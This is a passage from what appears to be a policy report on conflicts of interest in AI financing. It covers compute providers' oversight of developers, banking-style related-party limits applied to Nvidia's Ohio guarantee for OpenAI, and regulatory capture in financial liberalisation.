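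Two earlier cases at OpenAI come closer to direct evidence. In 2024 The New York Times reported a former employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run small tests without the board's review. Microsoft, a financier with access to the model, had bypassed a safety check, but the tests don't show that it pressured OpenAI.

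In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Investors pushed for his return, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days. During the dispute, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the board hadn't dismissed Altman over product safety concerns. The case shows that a financier could help reverse a major board decision, but it doesn't show that Microsoft helped reverse a safety decision. The employees' threat to leave may also have mattered more than Microsoft's actions.

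### Compute providers as checkers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies that rent out compute help governments oversee developers. These companies would identify customers who use more than a set amount of compute, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. The proposal is modelled on the rules that require banks to verify who their customers are.

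Providers already have most of the data because they bill by the chip-hour. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. If a chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run reaches that threshold after about 70 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers, besides keeping records, protect models from theft, verify some of what developers report and, in some cases, cut off developers that break the rules. The researchers think providers could probably tell large-scale training from ordinary use without reading the customer's data. This could help confirm that a developer had stopped training after announcing a pause. But a provider currently needs access to a developer's code and data to check whether the developer ran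 a particular safety test.

The scheme is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners. Heim and colleagues warn that such firms have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both gain from rapid progress. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Amazon both supplies Anthropic and owns shares in it.

Suppose a provider's accurate report to the government would halt a developer's work for a month and excuse the developer from paying the provider $917 million. If inspectors catch one false report in ten, the fine would have to exceed about $9 billion to make lying unprofitable for the provider, even before counting its shares in the developer. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer would still have to pay during the halt, so the provider would lose no fees by telling the truth. Such a contract could therefore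 make the provider more willing to report a problem, even though it makes the developer less willing to pause.

For these close partnerships, Heim and colleagues call for more outside scrutiny and reporting, and suggest a scheme to protect whistleblowers. In the longer term, they want rules that ensure "sufficient independence" between providers and customers, perhaps enforced through operating licences or access to advanced chips. They would also consider using competition law to limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude. They don't specify a maximum shareholding, and a cap alone wouldn't be enough, because a provider with no shares can still depend on one customer's fees.

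Independence also matters when the provider competes with the developer. SpaceXAI develops its own models, so it might gain from reporting Anthropic too readily or from studying how Anthropic uses the chips. Large developers spread their work over several providers, none of which sees all of it. Someone independent of the providers must therefore be able to inspect and compare their records.

### Would a financier ask for more safety?

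A financier with a lot to lose may want a developer to be more careful. Suppose an investor owns a fifth of a developer worth $1 trillion. Delaying a model for a month would cost the developer $2 billion, of which the investor's share is $400 million. If the delay reduces the risk of a company-destroying accident by one percentage point, it saves the investor $2 billion on average, so the investor should support it.

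Lenders have even less to gain from speed, so they should favour caution as long as the developer can keep paying them. A supplier that owns shares in several developers may also want all of them to be careful, since an accident at one could bring restrictions on the whole industry. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could harm its business, but also that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors.

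But a financier compares the cost of caution only with its own losses. Suppose the same delay would reduce the chance of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point. It would save the investor $200 million on average, half of what it costs, so the investor has a financial reason to oppose it. If the accident would also do $5 trillion of damage to everyone else, the delay would save them $5 billion on average. The investor would not bear most of that damage because it can lose only its shares.

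Financiers have the least reason to prevent harms that nobody can trace to a particular developer. If a criminal used several companies' models to plan an attack, the victims might not know whom to sue. Financiers also have little reason to worry about harms that develop slowly. An investor that expects to sell its shares after a stock-market listing next year would gain from an early release and might have sold them all by the time the damage appeared.

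## Setting limits, approvals and separation

A financier that expects to sell its shares before any harm appears has little financial reason to restrain itself, and disclosing its stake doesn't change that. Banking law has dealt with a similar problem for decades by limiting how much a bank can lend to people and companies connected with it, restricting the terms of those loans, and keeping the borrower out of the decision to lend.

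### The rules for banks

Supervisors in most countries measure themselves against the Basel Core Principles, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision last revised in 2024. Under Principle 20, banks should deal with related parties only at arm's length. The board, excluding any directors with a conflict, should approve large loans to related parties in advance, and nobody who benefits from a loan should help grant or manage it. If a country caps a bank's total lending to related parties, the cap should be at least as strict as the one for a single unrelated borrower. The Principles aren't law, so each country must write its own rules.

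The main US rules are these:

| Rule | Who it covers | Limit | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 23A of the Federal Reserve Act | Affiliates, mainly companies that control the bank or share a controlling owner with it | 10% of capital and surplus for one affiliate, 20% for all | Collateral worth 100% to 130% of a loan |
| Section 23B of the same act | Affiliates | None | Terms at least as good for the bank as in a comparable deal with a stranger |
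| Regulation O | Directors, executive officers, owners of over 10% of a voting class, and companies they control | Generally 15% of capital and surplus for one insider, 100% for all | Market terms; board approval for larger loans |
| Large-exposure limit | Any borrower, together with firms connected to it | 25% of Tier 1 capital | 15% between the very largest banks |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity. Capital and surplus is a slightly wider measure that also includes some long-term debt and reserves for bad loans.

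Section 23A limits how much an owner can use a bank's insured deposits to fund or rescue the owner's other companies, known as the bank's affiliates. The limit covers loans, guarantees and purchases of an affiliate's shares. It also covers loans to outsiders when the money goes to an affiliate. If the bank lends an unrelated borrower $50 million, and the borrower uses it to buy a building from an affiliate, the bank must treat the loan as one to the affiliate.

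Regulators can waive the limit, however. In August 2007, as credit markets froze, the Federal Reserve let Citibank and Bank of America each lend up to $25 billion through their affiliated brokers. Banks can also support a company they have never promised to help. That December, Citigroup took on $49 billion of assets from investment vehicles it managed, although it had no legal duty to. A cap that excludes unwritten support can therefore miss a large part of the risk.

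Section 23B prevents cheap loans to affiliates. If no comparable deal exists, the bank must offer the affiliate terms that it would in good faith offer an unrelated company. This good-faith test would often apply in compute finance, where comparable deals are scarce, but a bank can easily claim good faith and an outsider can rarely disprove it.

Regulation O prevents bank directors from approving cheap credit for themselves. The board must approve any loan that takes an insider's total borrowing above $500,000, or above a lower threshold at small banks, and a director with an interest in the loan can't take part in the vote. Two banks could get around this by lending to each other's directors, so in 1978 Congress banned preferential loans to the insiders of a bank with which the lender has a correspondent account.

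The definition of an insider can also be too broad. Large index-fund managers own more than 10% of many banks, and Regulation O could treat the thousands of other companies in their funds as connected to them. Since 2019, US regulators have repeatedly agreed not to enforce the rule against ordinary loans to those companies. A similar definition in rules for compute financing would create the same problem, because these managers own shares in nearly every large technology company.

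The large-exposure limit stops one borrower's failure from ruining a bank, even if nobody at the bank has a conflict of interest. Under the Basel standard, two borrowers count as one if either controls the other, or if trouble at one would probably spread to the other. A bank has to consider, for example, whether one borrower gets at least half of its receipts from the other.

Banks have evaded such limits by splitting up loans or hiding them. The brothers Jake and C. H. Butcher controlled banks in Tennessee and Kentucky, and moved bad loans from one bank to another before examiners arrived. In November 1982 federal examiners entered the banks at the same time, so the brothers could no longer hide the loans this way. Anyone enforcing a cap on compute finance would likewise need to examine all of a financier's vehicles on the same date.

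### The Ohio guarantee against a 10% cap

Nvidia reported equity of $229.0 billion on 26 July 2026, about three weeks before it signed the Ohio guarantee. A cap of 10% of equity would have been $22.9 billion, and the guarantee's maximum of $105 billion was about 4.6 times that amount.

Nvidia's equity has grown since. In the quarter to 25 October, it earned $65.3 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. That would put its equity at roughly $266 billion, ignoring smaller items such as share-based pay.

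| | 26 July | 25 October (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' equity | $229.0 billion | $266 billion |
| 10% cap | $22.9 billion | $27 billion |
| 25% cap | $57.2 billion | $67 billion |
| Maximum Ohio guarantee, as a share of equity | 46% | 39% |
| The same plus $31.5 billion of shares in OpenAI and SB Energy | 60% | 51% |

If the guarantee were split equally among the nine buildings, Nvidia could have backed one building under the July cap and two under the October cap. But section 23A also counts shares, and Nvidia's $30 billion of OpenAI shares would exceed a 10% cap on their own.

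The 10% figure is a demanding benchmark, because Congress chose it for affiliates and OpenAI isn't an affiliate of Nvidia. The 25% limit for ordinary borrowers is a fairer comparison, but the Ohio guarantee is well above that too. A bank would also have to deduct goodwill and other intangible assets from its capital. Nvidia had $24.1 billion of these in July, and deducting them would have lowered its 25% limit to about $51 billion.

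It would be harder to decide who belongs in OpenAI's group. SB Energy would probably belong, because its only data-centre customers are OpenAI and SoftBank. So would an AI cloud company that earned most of its revenue from OpenAI. Nvidia's promises to rent unsold capacity from such companies would then count as exposure to OpenAI, even though the contracts don't name OpenAI. Outsiders can't calculate this exposure because Nvidia doesn't publish a full list of its investments in other companies. ANI's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) reports that Nvidia held $109.7 billion of these investments in October.

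### Why no such cap applies

The US limits on banks exist mainly because the government insures deposits and lends to banks in trouble, so taxpayers could pay for a bank owner's mistakes. Nvidia isn't a bank, and its shareholders chose to buy their shares, can sell them, and have no insurance against losses.

Nvidia's only limits are therefore those it sets itself or accepts in a contract. In November, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive and finance chief, told analysts that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating" future investments, commitments and guarantees. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’* puts Nvidia's commitments to AI cloud companies at $32 billion in October, down from $36 billion a quarter earlier. But its guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion over the same period, so the decline doesn't show that its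 total support fell.

Nvidia could easily avoid a cap that covered only guarantees by buying more shares in the customer, giving it longer to pay, or renting capacity from it. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in one quarter. Nvidia attributes these commitments to its own research and development, which is plausible for a company that designs chips and trains models. An enforcer would still have to check whether Nvidia needed the capacity or was helping a customer that couldn't rent it to anyone else.

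Lenders could enforce a cap on Nvidia's guarantees without any new law. When Nvidia raised $24.9 billion of debt in the quarter to July, the buyers could have asked it to promise such a cap, though investors rarely ask this of a company as profitable as Nvidia. A promise by the board would be weaker, because the board could change it to win a large order.

A cap would mostly burden customers. Five companies as large as Nvidia would have had to split the Ohio guarantee to keep each one's share below 10% of its equity, and very few companies are that large. OpenAI would probably have rented fewer buildings or paid more for them. But a landlord with five guarantors would depend less on the chip industry if some of them were in other industries.

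A cap based on equity would also tend to tighten in a downturn. Nvidia's investments equal about 41% of its estimated equity in October. If they lost half their value, its equity would fall by about $55 billion before tax and a cap set at 10% of equity would fall by $5.5 billion, probably when its customers were also in trouble. Share buybacks would also lower the cap, by $1 billion for every $10 billion spent, and in October Nvidia still had board approval to spend $227.3 billion on them.

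### Maximum exposure and expected loss

Nvidia's exposure in Ohio will rise as the buildings open, peak at $105 billion, and then fall as OpenAI pays its rent. ABC Color reports that the first part of the guarantee should take effect in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which falls mostly in 2028. Nvidia expects the rest to follow by 2030.

The expected loss is the chance of a default, times the amount at risk when it happens, times the share of that amount Nvidia couldn't recover. Suppose OpenAI has a 20% chance of defaulting at some point, Nvidia's exposure would then be $70 billion, and new tenants would cover 60% of it. The expected loss is 20% × $70 billion × 40%, or $5.6 billion, about 5% of the headline figure.

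If OpenAI defaulted at the peak and new tenants covered only a fifth of the exposure, Nvidia would pay $84 billion, fifteen times as much. Its shares in OpenAI might become worthless at the same time. A cap protects against this case, which is why banks measure large exposures mostly by the full amount at risk rather than the average loss. Nvidia can fairly object when critics treat $105 billion as a debt, but that objection is a weak argument against a cap.

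A useful cap has to count a guarantee from the day the company signs it. If a cap applied only to guarantees already in effect, Nvidia could sign all nine today and not exceed it until about 2028, when it could no longer withdraw. Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by November, but the Ohio guarantee had not yet taken effect, so this is no evidence that it is safe.

### Approval by people without an interest

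Approval by independent directors is much less restrictive than a cap because it doesn't stop any deal the directors consider worthwhile. At SB Energy, directors who work for SoftBank or OpenAI shouldn't vote on OpenAI's leases. SoftBank owns SB Energy, the landlord, and part of OpenAI, the tenant, so even a director acting in SoftBank's interest might accept a rent that was bad for SB Energy's other shareholders.

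The main drawback of excluding conflicted directors from a vote is delay, and perhaps worse decisions if the remaining directors don't understand the business. A controlling owner can also choose directors who have no formal tie but expect to keep a well-paid seat. At Banco Serfin, eleven of the forty-four directors were related to one another, so excluding only the borrower would have left many sympathetic relatives voting.

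Courts and stock exchanges do most of the enforcement. Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade and SB Energy plans to list, requires the audit committee or another independent part of the board to review related-party deals. Under Delaware law, an insider deal can be protected from being overturned in court if properly informed directors with no interest in it approve it. Neither rule helps much when the companies in a deal don't count as related, so a board would have to adopt its own rule to cover deals with a supplier that holds a 3.5% stake.

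Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision. For it to work, the person shouldn't vote, see the confidential papers, attend the discussion or lobby colleagues beforehand. If Sam Altman still has his early investment in SB Energy, for example, someone else at OpenAI should negotiate the rent and decide whether to accept it. The same rule could apply at Nvidia if a relative of the chief executive helped to negotiate a deal, in which case one of the two would stay out of it.

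When someone is recused, the company loses the use of that person's knowledge, which may matter a lot if the person is the founder who knows the other side best. The company can reduce this loss by letting the recused person answer written questions and keeping the answers in the minutes. The person could still evade the rule by discussing the deal informally, off the record. The board's chair would have to prevent this, since outsiders can check only whether the minutes mention a recusal. If most of the board would have to be recused, recusal isn't enough, and shareholders without a stake in the other company should vote on the deal.

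### Independent opinions on price

In a fairness opinion, an investment bank or valuation firm concludes that the financial terms of a deal are fair to a particular company. The fee for an opinion is small compared with a $105 billion guarantee. An opinion is most useful when the price has several parts, as when a company pays for a guarantee with warrants and exclusivity.

Companies can easily buy a favourable fairness opinion by choosing an adviser known to be accommodating, or by paying most of the fee only if the deal closes. US brokerage rules allow such contingent fees, but require firms to disclose them in opinions that they know public shareholders will see. The opinion may also be too narrow. A price can be fair to SB Energy but poor for OpenAI, and an opinion written for either company wouldn't cover the interests of policyholders whose insurer bought the debt. An investment bank's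 valuation also helped San Jacinto, a savings and loan, win approval for its disastrous swap.

Independent directors should therefore choose the adviser, pay it a fixed fee and ask to see the assumptions. Burke lists Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan as SB Energy's advisers in Ohio and Morgan Stanley as Nvidia's. None of the three would be a good choice to give the opinion. Goldman is also a partner in Nvidia's financing platforms, which is a second reason not to choose it.

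### Keeping credit decisions away from sales

Banks usually separate the people who find borrowers from those who approve loans. A chipmaker can do the same by having a credit team price every guarantee. The team would report to the finance chief or the board, and its pay would not depend on chip sales. It would charge the sales division for each guarantee. In the $1 billion rent guarantee discussed earlier, for example, the warrants were worth $40 million less than the guarantee's expected cost. The team would charge the sales division that $40 million, reducing the division's profit on the chips from $300 million to $260 million.

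The deal would still go ahead, as it should if the estimates are right. The charge would matter for a deal with a small profit on the chips and a large guarantee. Salespeople might otherwise close such a deal because the loss would appear years later in another department. Holding back part of their bonuses until the guarantee expires would have a similar effect.

Keeping the credit team separate from the sales team adds to salary costs and loses some sales. It also loses information, because salespeople know customers that credit analysts have never met. A chief executive who wants a sale is the person most likely to bypass the separation, by overruling the credit team or replacing its head. The audit committee can enforce the separation by reviewing every such case.

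Nvidia had a weak form of this check in 2026. Kress, the finance chief, doubted the size of the Ohio deal, while Jensen Huang was its main promoter. Fortune (2026) reports that the guarantee had shrunk to "less than $120 billion" by 14 August, three days before the companies signed. Her doubts may not have been the main reason. When Huang was absent in November, Kress held both jobs. The arrangement was short and probably unavoidable, but for eleven days nobody below the board could refuse her a guarantee.

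### Limits on exclusivity

Burke describes Nvidia's Ohio guarantee as a "purchase of exclusivity" from OpenAI, which had spent the previous year adding AMD, Broadcom and its own designs to its sources of chips. Exclusivity gives Nvidia a return on its risk, so banning it entirely would probably end many guarantees. The simplest limit is to let exclusivity last only as long as the guarantee. If OpenAI earned a credit rating that released Nvidia from the guarantee, OpenAI could then use other chips in Ohio.

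A second limit would end exclusivity after a default. The landlord could then choose from more tenants, which would reduce the risk to its lenders and probably reduce what Nvidia owes, although Nvidia may prefer paying more to letting a rival take over the site.

European competition rules provide a benchmark for the length. They automatically protect agreements that make a buyer purchase more than 80% of its needs from one supplier only if those agreements last five years or less and neither company has more than 30% of its market. These rules wouldn't apply directly to one campus in Ohio, especially as OpenAI can use other chips elsewhere, but twenty years is a long time in an industry that replaces its main product every year or two.

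If the exclusivity period were shorter, Nvidia would ask for something else, such as a fee or more shares. Nvidia could also keep rivals out without a contract by designing the power and cooling around its own systems. Competition authorities can challenge exclusive contracts that harm competition, but usually only after a long investigation. A landlord or its lenders could act sooner by refusing to sign such contracts.

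### Roles that one firm shouldn't combine

Some conflicts remain even if everyone discloses them and negotiates a fair price. Nvidia has a say in whether each Ohio building is ready for service, and its guarantee starts to matter only once the building is ready. An independent engineer could decide instead, and the cost would be small because construction lenders already use such engineers. The engineer might favour whichever company offered more work, so the lenders should appoint and pay the engineer.

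The case for separation is also strong where a compute provider would report on a developer it partly owns. The provider might still supply the records, but someone else should check them. A third candidate for separation is a director who serves two competing developers. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US competition law, already bans many such arrangements between competitors. It doesn't bar a chipmaker's executive from joining a customer's board, and a company can replace its director with a board observer, who hears nearly as much. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce the section, would have to watch observers too.

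Companies can get around a ban on combined roles by moving one role into a subsidiary, so the ban has to cover everyone under the same control, and preferably also advisers who depend on the same client for most of their income.

### Limits compared with outright bans

After its banking collapse, Chile limited related lending but didn't ban it. Its banking law forbids banks from giving related borrowers better terms than others. A bank can lend one related group no more than 5% of its capital, or 25% if collateral covers the excess, and its loans to all related parties together can't exceed its capital. The supervisor's rules also treat some borrowers as related because of how the bank treats them, for example if it gives them unusually generous terms for no clear reason. This may expose a banker who lends on such terms to a company he secretly owns through a front.

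Chile hasn't had another systemic banking crisis since, and its banks kept lending as the economy grew in the 1990s. But Chile also strengthened its supervisors, limited its deposit guarantee and made banks disclose more, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the lending limits.

Mexico tightened its rules in stages after the 1995 crisis. Its law now caps a bank's total related lending at 35% of its core capital and requires the board to approve larger related loans. The country also replaced its unlimited deposit guarantee and let foreign banks buy most of the banking system. The economic historian Stephen Haber found in *Mexico's Experiments with Bank Privatization and Liberalization* (2005) that the banks became more stable but lent little to private firms. Related-lending rules may have contributed to the low lending, but weak courts and cautious new owners are at least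 as likely to explain it.

In June 2020 the Mexican authorities closed Banco Ahorro Famsa, which belonged to a retail group, and found that its dealings with related parties had exceeded the legal limits. The state's deposit insurer had to repay most of its depositors. But the damage was confined to one small bank, whereas in 1995 the same practice was common across the banking system.

A limit on lending to related parties achieves little when the bank decides who counts as related. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, reported modest lending to its owners. When the state took it over in December 2016, the central bank said that 97% of its corporate loans had gone to companies connected with the owners. They denied wrongdoing, but in 2025 the High Court in London found them liable for a fraud of almost $2 billion. A 2015 law had let the central bank presume that a borrower was related unless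 the lender could prove otherwise. Shifting the burden of proof in this way seems more useful than lowering the limit.

For more than fifty years, Brazil generally banned banks from lending to their directors or large shareholders. Some bankers responded by financing each other's companies, a practice Brazilians called *troca de chumbo* (exchanging gunfire). In 2018 Brazil legalized such loans, which supervisors can count more easily than disguised ones, but required market terms and capped all related lending at 10% of a bank's equity.

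Bans work better when people can easily do without the thing banned. Since 2002, US law has barred public companies from lending to their own directors and executives, apart from some ordinary consumer and bank loans. A rich executive can borrow from a bank instead. OpenAI had no such alternative in Ohio, where the landlord wouldn't sign the lease without Nvidia's guarantee. If a law banned chipmakers' guarantees, chipmakers could instead offer discounts, shares or promises to rent back capacity, which lenders would find harder to value than a guarantee with a published maximum.

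In *Related Lending and Banking Development* (2011), Robert Cull, Stephen Haber and Masami Imai compared countries and found that related lending was associated with weaker banking systems where the rule of law was weak, but not where it was strong. US courts are strong, which is a reason to limit related-party compute deals there rather than ban them. But chip supply and developers' projects are international, and a guarantee for a data centre in a country with weak courts might need a stricter rule.

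It is reasonable to limit how much money a firm with a conflict of interest can provide, and to ban it from certain roles, such as judging whether a building is finished. Few firms can provide tens of billions of dollars, so banning one from financing a useful project could stop it, but many engineers can judge whether the building is finished.

### The lightest tool for each tie

| Tie | Lightest tool | Who enforces it | When it isn't enough |
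|---|---|---|---|
| Small shareholding without votes | Recusal of anyone the shareholder appointed | Board chair | The holder also has a veto or sells the firm most of its chips |
| One owner behind landlord and tenant | Approval by directors independent of that owner | Exchange and courts | The owner chooses all the directors |
| Executive or relative with a personal stake | Recusal from talks as well as the vote | Audit committee | The person runs the company |
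| Supplier lending to its customer | Separate credit team that charges sales for the risk | Audit committee | The chief executive often overrules the team |
| Large guarantee for one customer | Cap that counts shares, guarantees and rent-back promises together | Lenders, through covenants | Losses could fall on insured savers or taxpayers |
| Warrants or discounts as payment | Opinion from a valuer on a fixed fee | Independent directors | No comparable deal exists and the valuer relies on the seller's forecasts |
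| Exclusivity in return for support | End exclusivity when the guarantee ends | Landlord and its lenders | The supplier dominates the market |
| Adviser that is also a financing partner | A different firm writes the opinion | Independent directors | Every large bank works for the same supplier |
| Guarantor that helps decide if a building is ready | Independent engineer | Lenders | The engineer depends on the guarantor for work |
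| Compute provider that checks a developer it part-owns | Ban on combining the roles | Public authority | The checker depends on the provider's data |
| Unwritten promise of support | Count it towards the cap and put it in writing | Auditor | The customer is already spending money in reliance on it |

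## How regulators were captured during financial liberalisation

Before 1995, Mexican law let a bank lend up to 20% of its portfolio to related parties. Banks often exceeded even this generous limit, according to *Mexico's Experiments with Bank Privatization and Liberalization, 1991-2002* (Haber, 2004). Mexico's supervisor may have let this happen because it misjudged the banks, lacked the staff to examine them, or served their owners at the public's expense. Only the last is regulatory capture, which a larger staff would not fix because a captured supervisor doesn't want to find bad loans.

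### Why an industry might win

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the best-known account of regulatory capture, although he never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler treated regulation as a product that firms can acquire from the government, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. Existing firms often prefer barriers to entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

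Stigler had to explain why the public loses to industries it outnumbers. According to ProMarket (2021), he took the answer from Mancur Olson, who studied why some groups organise more easily than others. Suppose a rule would bring five lenders a total of $1 billion a year and cost 100 million customers $12 each. The rule would do more harm than good, since customers would lose $1.2 billion in total. But each lender would gain $200 million, so it would spend $10 million on lobbying even if the other four spent nothing. A customer who spent an afternoon reading about the rule would use up more than $12 worth of time. The lenders can also reward helpful politicians with campaign money or a job after they leave office.

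Regulators can also come to favour an industry without anyone buying their help. The legal scholar Richard Posner observed in 1969 that regulators work so closely with one industry that they are exposed to strong pressure from it (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2010). James Kwak argued in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially.

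Regulators also depend on the industry for information. Paech writes in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that before 2008, banks knew far more than their supervisors did, as AI companies do now. A supervisor who has to ask a bank how to value its loans will often end up using the bank's valuation.

The effect of future job prospects is less obvious. A supervisor who hopes to work for a bank may go easy on it or may try to impress it by being thorough.

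### Telling capture from honest failure

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and worked for it. Showing that a bad outcome suited the industry meets only part of this standard.

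Internal records and the pattern of mistakes can help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | Honest error | Too few staff or powers | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records | Examiners thought the loans were sound | Nobody examined the loans | Examiners reported a problem and their superiors ignored it |
| Which banks escape | No link to influence | Those that are hardest to examine | Those with the most influence |
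| After the supervisor gets more staff | Little change until its beliefs change | More bad loans found | Little change at favoured banks |

The second row can mislead, because the most influential banks are often also the largest and hardest to examine.

American banking allows a rare comparison between regulators, because federal and state supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks on a schedule the banks can't choose. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that federal supervisors downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient.

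The researchers attributed the gap mainly to differences in how much weight supervisors gave the local economy, and partly to differences in their resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient to improve their own job prospects. Kwak's milder kind of capture is harder to rule out, because supervisors may have picked up their concern about local jobs from local bankers.

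### Freeing loans before training supervisors

Financial liberalisation, the removal of state control over interest rates, lending, entry and ownership in banking, made supervision much harder. If a bank pays 6% on deposits and a borrower has a 10% chance of repaying nothing, the bank has to charge about 18% to break even. If the government caps loan rates at 12%, the bank turns the borrower away, and the supervisor only has to check that the bank obeyed the cap. Without the cap, the bank can lend at 25%, and the supervisor has to judge whether that rate covers the risk.

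When a financial system is first liberalised, bankers who have spent years lending to the government or against solid collateral have little practice in assessing risky businesses. *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 1998) points out that supervisors, too, can only learn their work gradually, by doing it. Until then, they are likely to rely on the banks' own explanations, and the banks have more to gain from influencing them. Inexperience also makes capture harder to prove, because an honest beginner would miss many of the bad loans that a captured supervisor would ignore.

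Demirgüç-Kunt, of the World Bank, and Detragiache, of the International Monetary Fund, tested whether liberalisation led to banking crises in 53 countries between 1980 and 1995. They dated it from the first year in which a country freed some bank interest rates. They counted a crisis if at least one of these things happened:

- More than 10% of the banking system's assets were non-performing, meaning roughly that borrowers had stopped paying.
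- A rescue cost at least 2% of GDP.
- The government nationalised banks on a large scale.
- Depositors ran on many banks, or the government took emergency measures such as freezing deposits.

Liberalised periods made up 63% of the observations but 78% of the crises, so crises were about twice as frequent after liberalisation as before it. The researchers adjusted for growth, inflation, real interest rates, income per head and several other factors, using a logit model, a regression that estimates the odds of an event. Liberalisation still raised the odds of a crisis. The model correctly classified 20 of the 26 crises in liberalised systems. When the researchers reran the model as if those countries had kept their financial controls, it predicted only 9 of the 20.

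The effect was weak in the first three years and appeared only later. This fits the idea that risky loans take time to go bad, though the delay could also be because many countries freed their interest rates gradually.

Liberalisation was much more dangerous where the rule of law was weak. The table uses the study's estimates to show the yearly chance of a crisis for a country where it would otherwise have been 3%.

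| Law-and-order score (0 to 6) | Effect on the odds of a crisis | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 times as high | 15% |
| 3 | 1.7 times as high | 5% |
| 6 | About half as high | 1.6% |

Less corruption and better contract enforcement also reduced the danger. But the corruption score covers a country's whole government, so it can't show whether banks had captured their supervisors. Countries with weak courts may also have had weak banks for reasons the scores didn't measure.

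Later studies disagree about the main result. Majerbi and Rachdi (2014), in *Systemic Banking Crises, Financial Liberalization and Governance*, used a broader measure of liberalisation in 53 countries and again linked it to crises. Boukef Jlassi and Hamdi, in *Financial liberalization, disaggregated capital flows and banking crisis*, found that liberalisation did not trigger crises in 58 developing countries from 1984 to 2007. Their sample excludes rich countries and ends twelve years later than the original study's, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the effect depends on the countries, the years and the measure.

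Keeping controls can also hold back financial development. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found that in countries where interest rates had been below inflation, the financial system ended up more developed after liberalisation, even if there was a crisis. Their results are better support for training supervisors before liberalising than for keeping the controls.

### How competition makes gambling attractive

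In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz explain another danger: competition leaves a bank's owner with less to lose from a gamble. A bank that fails loses its licence and the future profits the licence would have brought. Economists call the value of those profits the bank's franchise value, and competition lowers it.

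Suppose a bank protected from competition earns a safe $10 million a year. At an interest rate of 10%, its future profits are worth $100 million today. The owner could instead make riskier loans for a year, with an 80% chance of adding $15 million to profits and a 20% chance of bankrupting the bank. If the bank fails, the owner gets nothing and the deposit insurer pays the depositors. Then the government lifts its cap on deposit rates, banks compete for savers, and the safe profit falls to $4 million a year.

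| | Protected bank | After competition |
|---|---|---|
| Safe profit this year | $10 million | $4 million |
| Value of future profits | $100 million | $40 million |
| **Owner's value if the bank plays safe** | **$110 million** | **$44 million** |
| **Owner's average value if it gambles** | **$100 million** | **$47.2 million** |

The gamble is as bad as before, but the owner now profits from it on average. In general, the owner gambles if the chance of success times the extra profit is greater than the chance of failure times everything the owner would lose. Here the expected gain is $12 million in both cases, while the expected loss falls from $22 million to $8.8 million.

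Requiring owners to put in more capital makes them bear more of the losses. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces future profits. Hellmann and colleagues therefore proposed combining it with a ceiling on deposit interest, which stops banks from competing their profits away. Savers would earn less as a result. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found some support for the argument in data on individual banks, whose franchise values tended to be lower in liberalised systems.

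Stigler expected industries to ask for protection from competition. The proposal by Hellmann and colleagues gives a bank supervisor a legitimate reason to grant it, which makes capture harder to recognise. To tell a captured supervisor from an honest one, an outsider would have to check whether the supervisor also imposed requirements the banks disliked, such as higher capital.

### Mexico from the sale to the rescue

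When Mexico sold its 18 state-owned commercial banks in 1991 and 1992, the government was both the seller and the regulator. Stricter rules would have lowered the price, and President Carlos Salinas's government badly needed the money. The buyers worried that the state, which had seized the banks in 1982, might seize them again. Haber argues that the government persuaded them to pay a high price by letting them risk very little of their own money.

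The government held the auctions in six rounds, and prices rose as fewer banks remained. The sale raised $12.4 billion, about three times the banks' book value (their recorded assets minus their debts), compared with 1.89 times in American bank mergers in the 1980s. A bidder's management skills counted only if the two highest bids were within 3% of each other, so in practice the highest bidder always won. A member of the committee that supervised the sale wrote in *Lessons from bank privatization in Mexico* that it "may be one of the most successful financial operations in recent years", which was true of it as a way of raising money.

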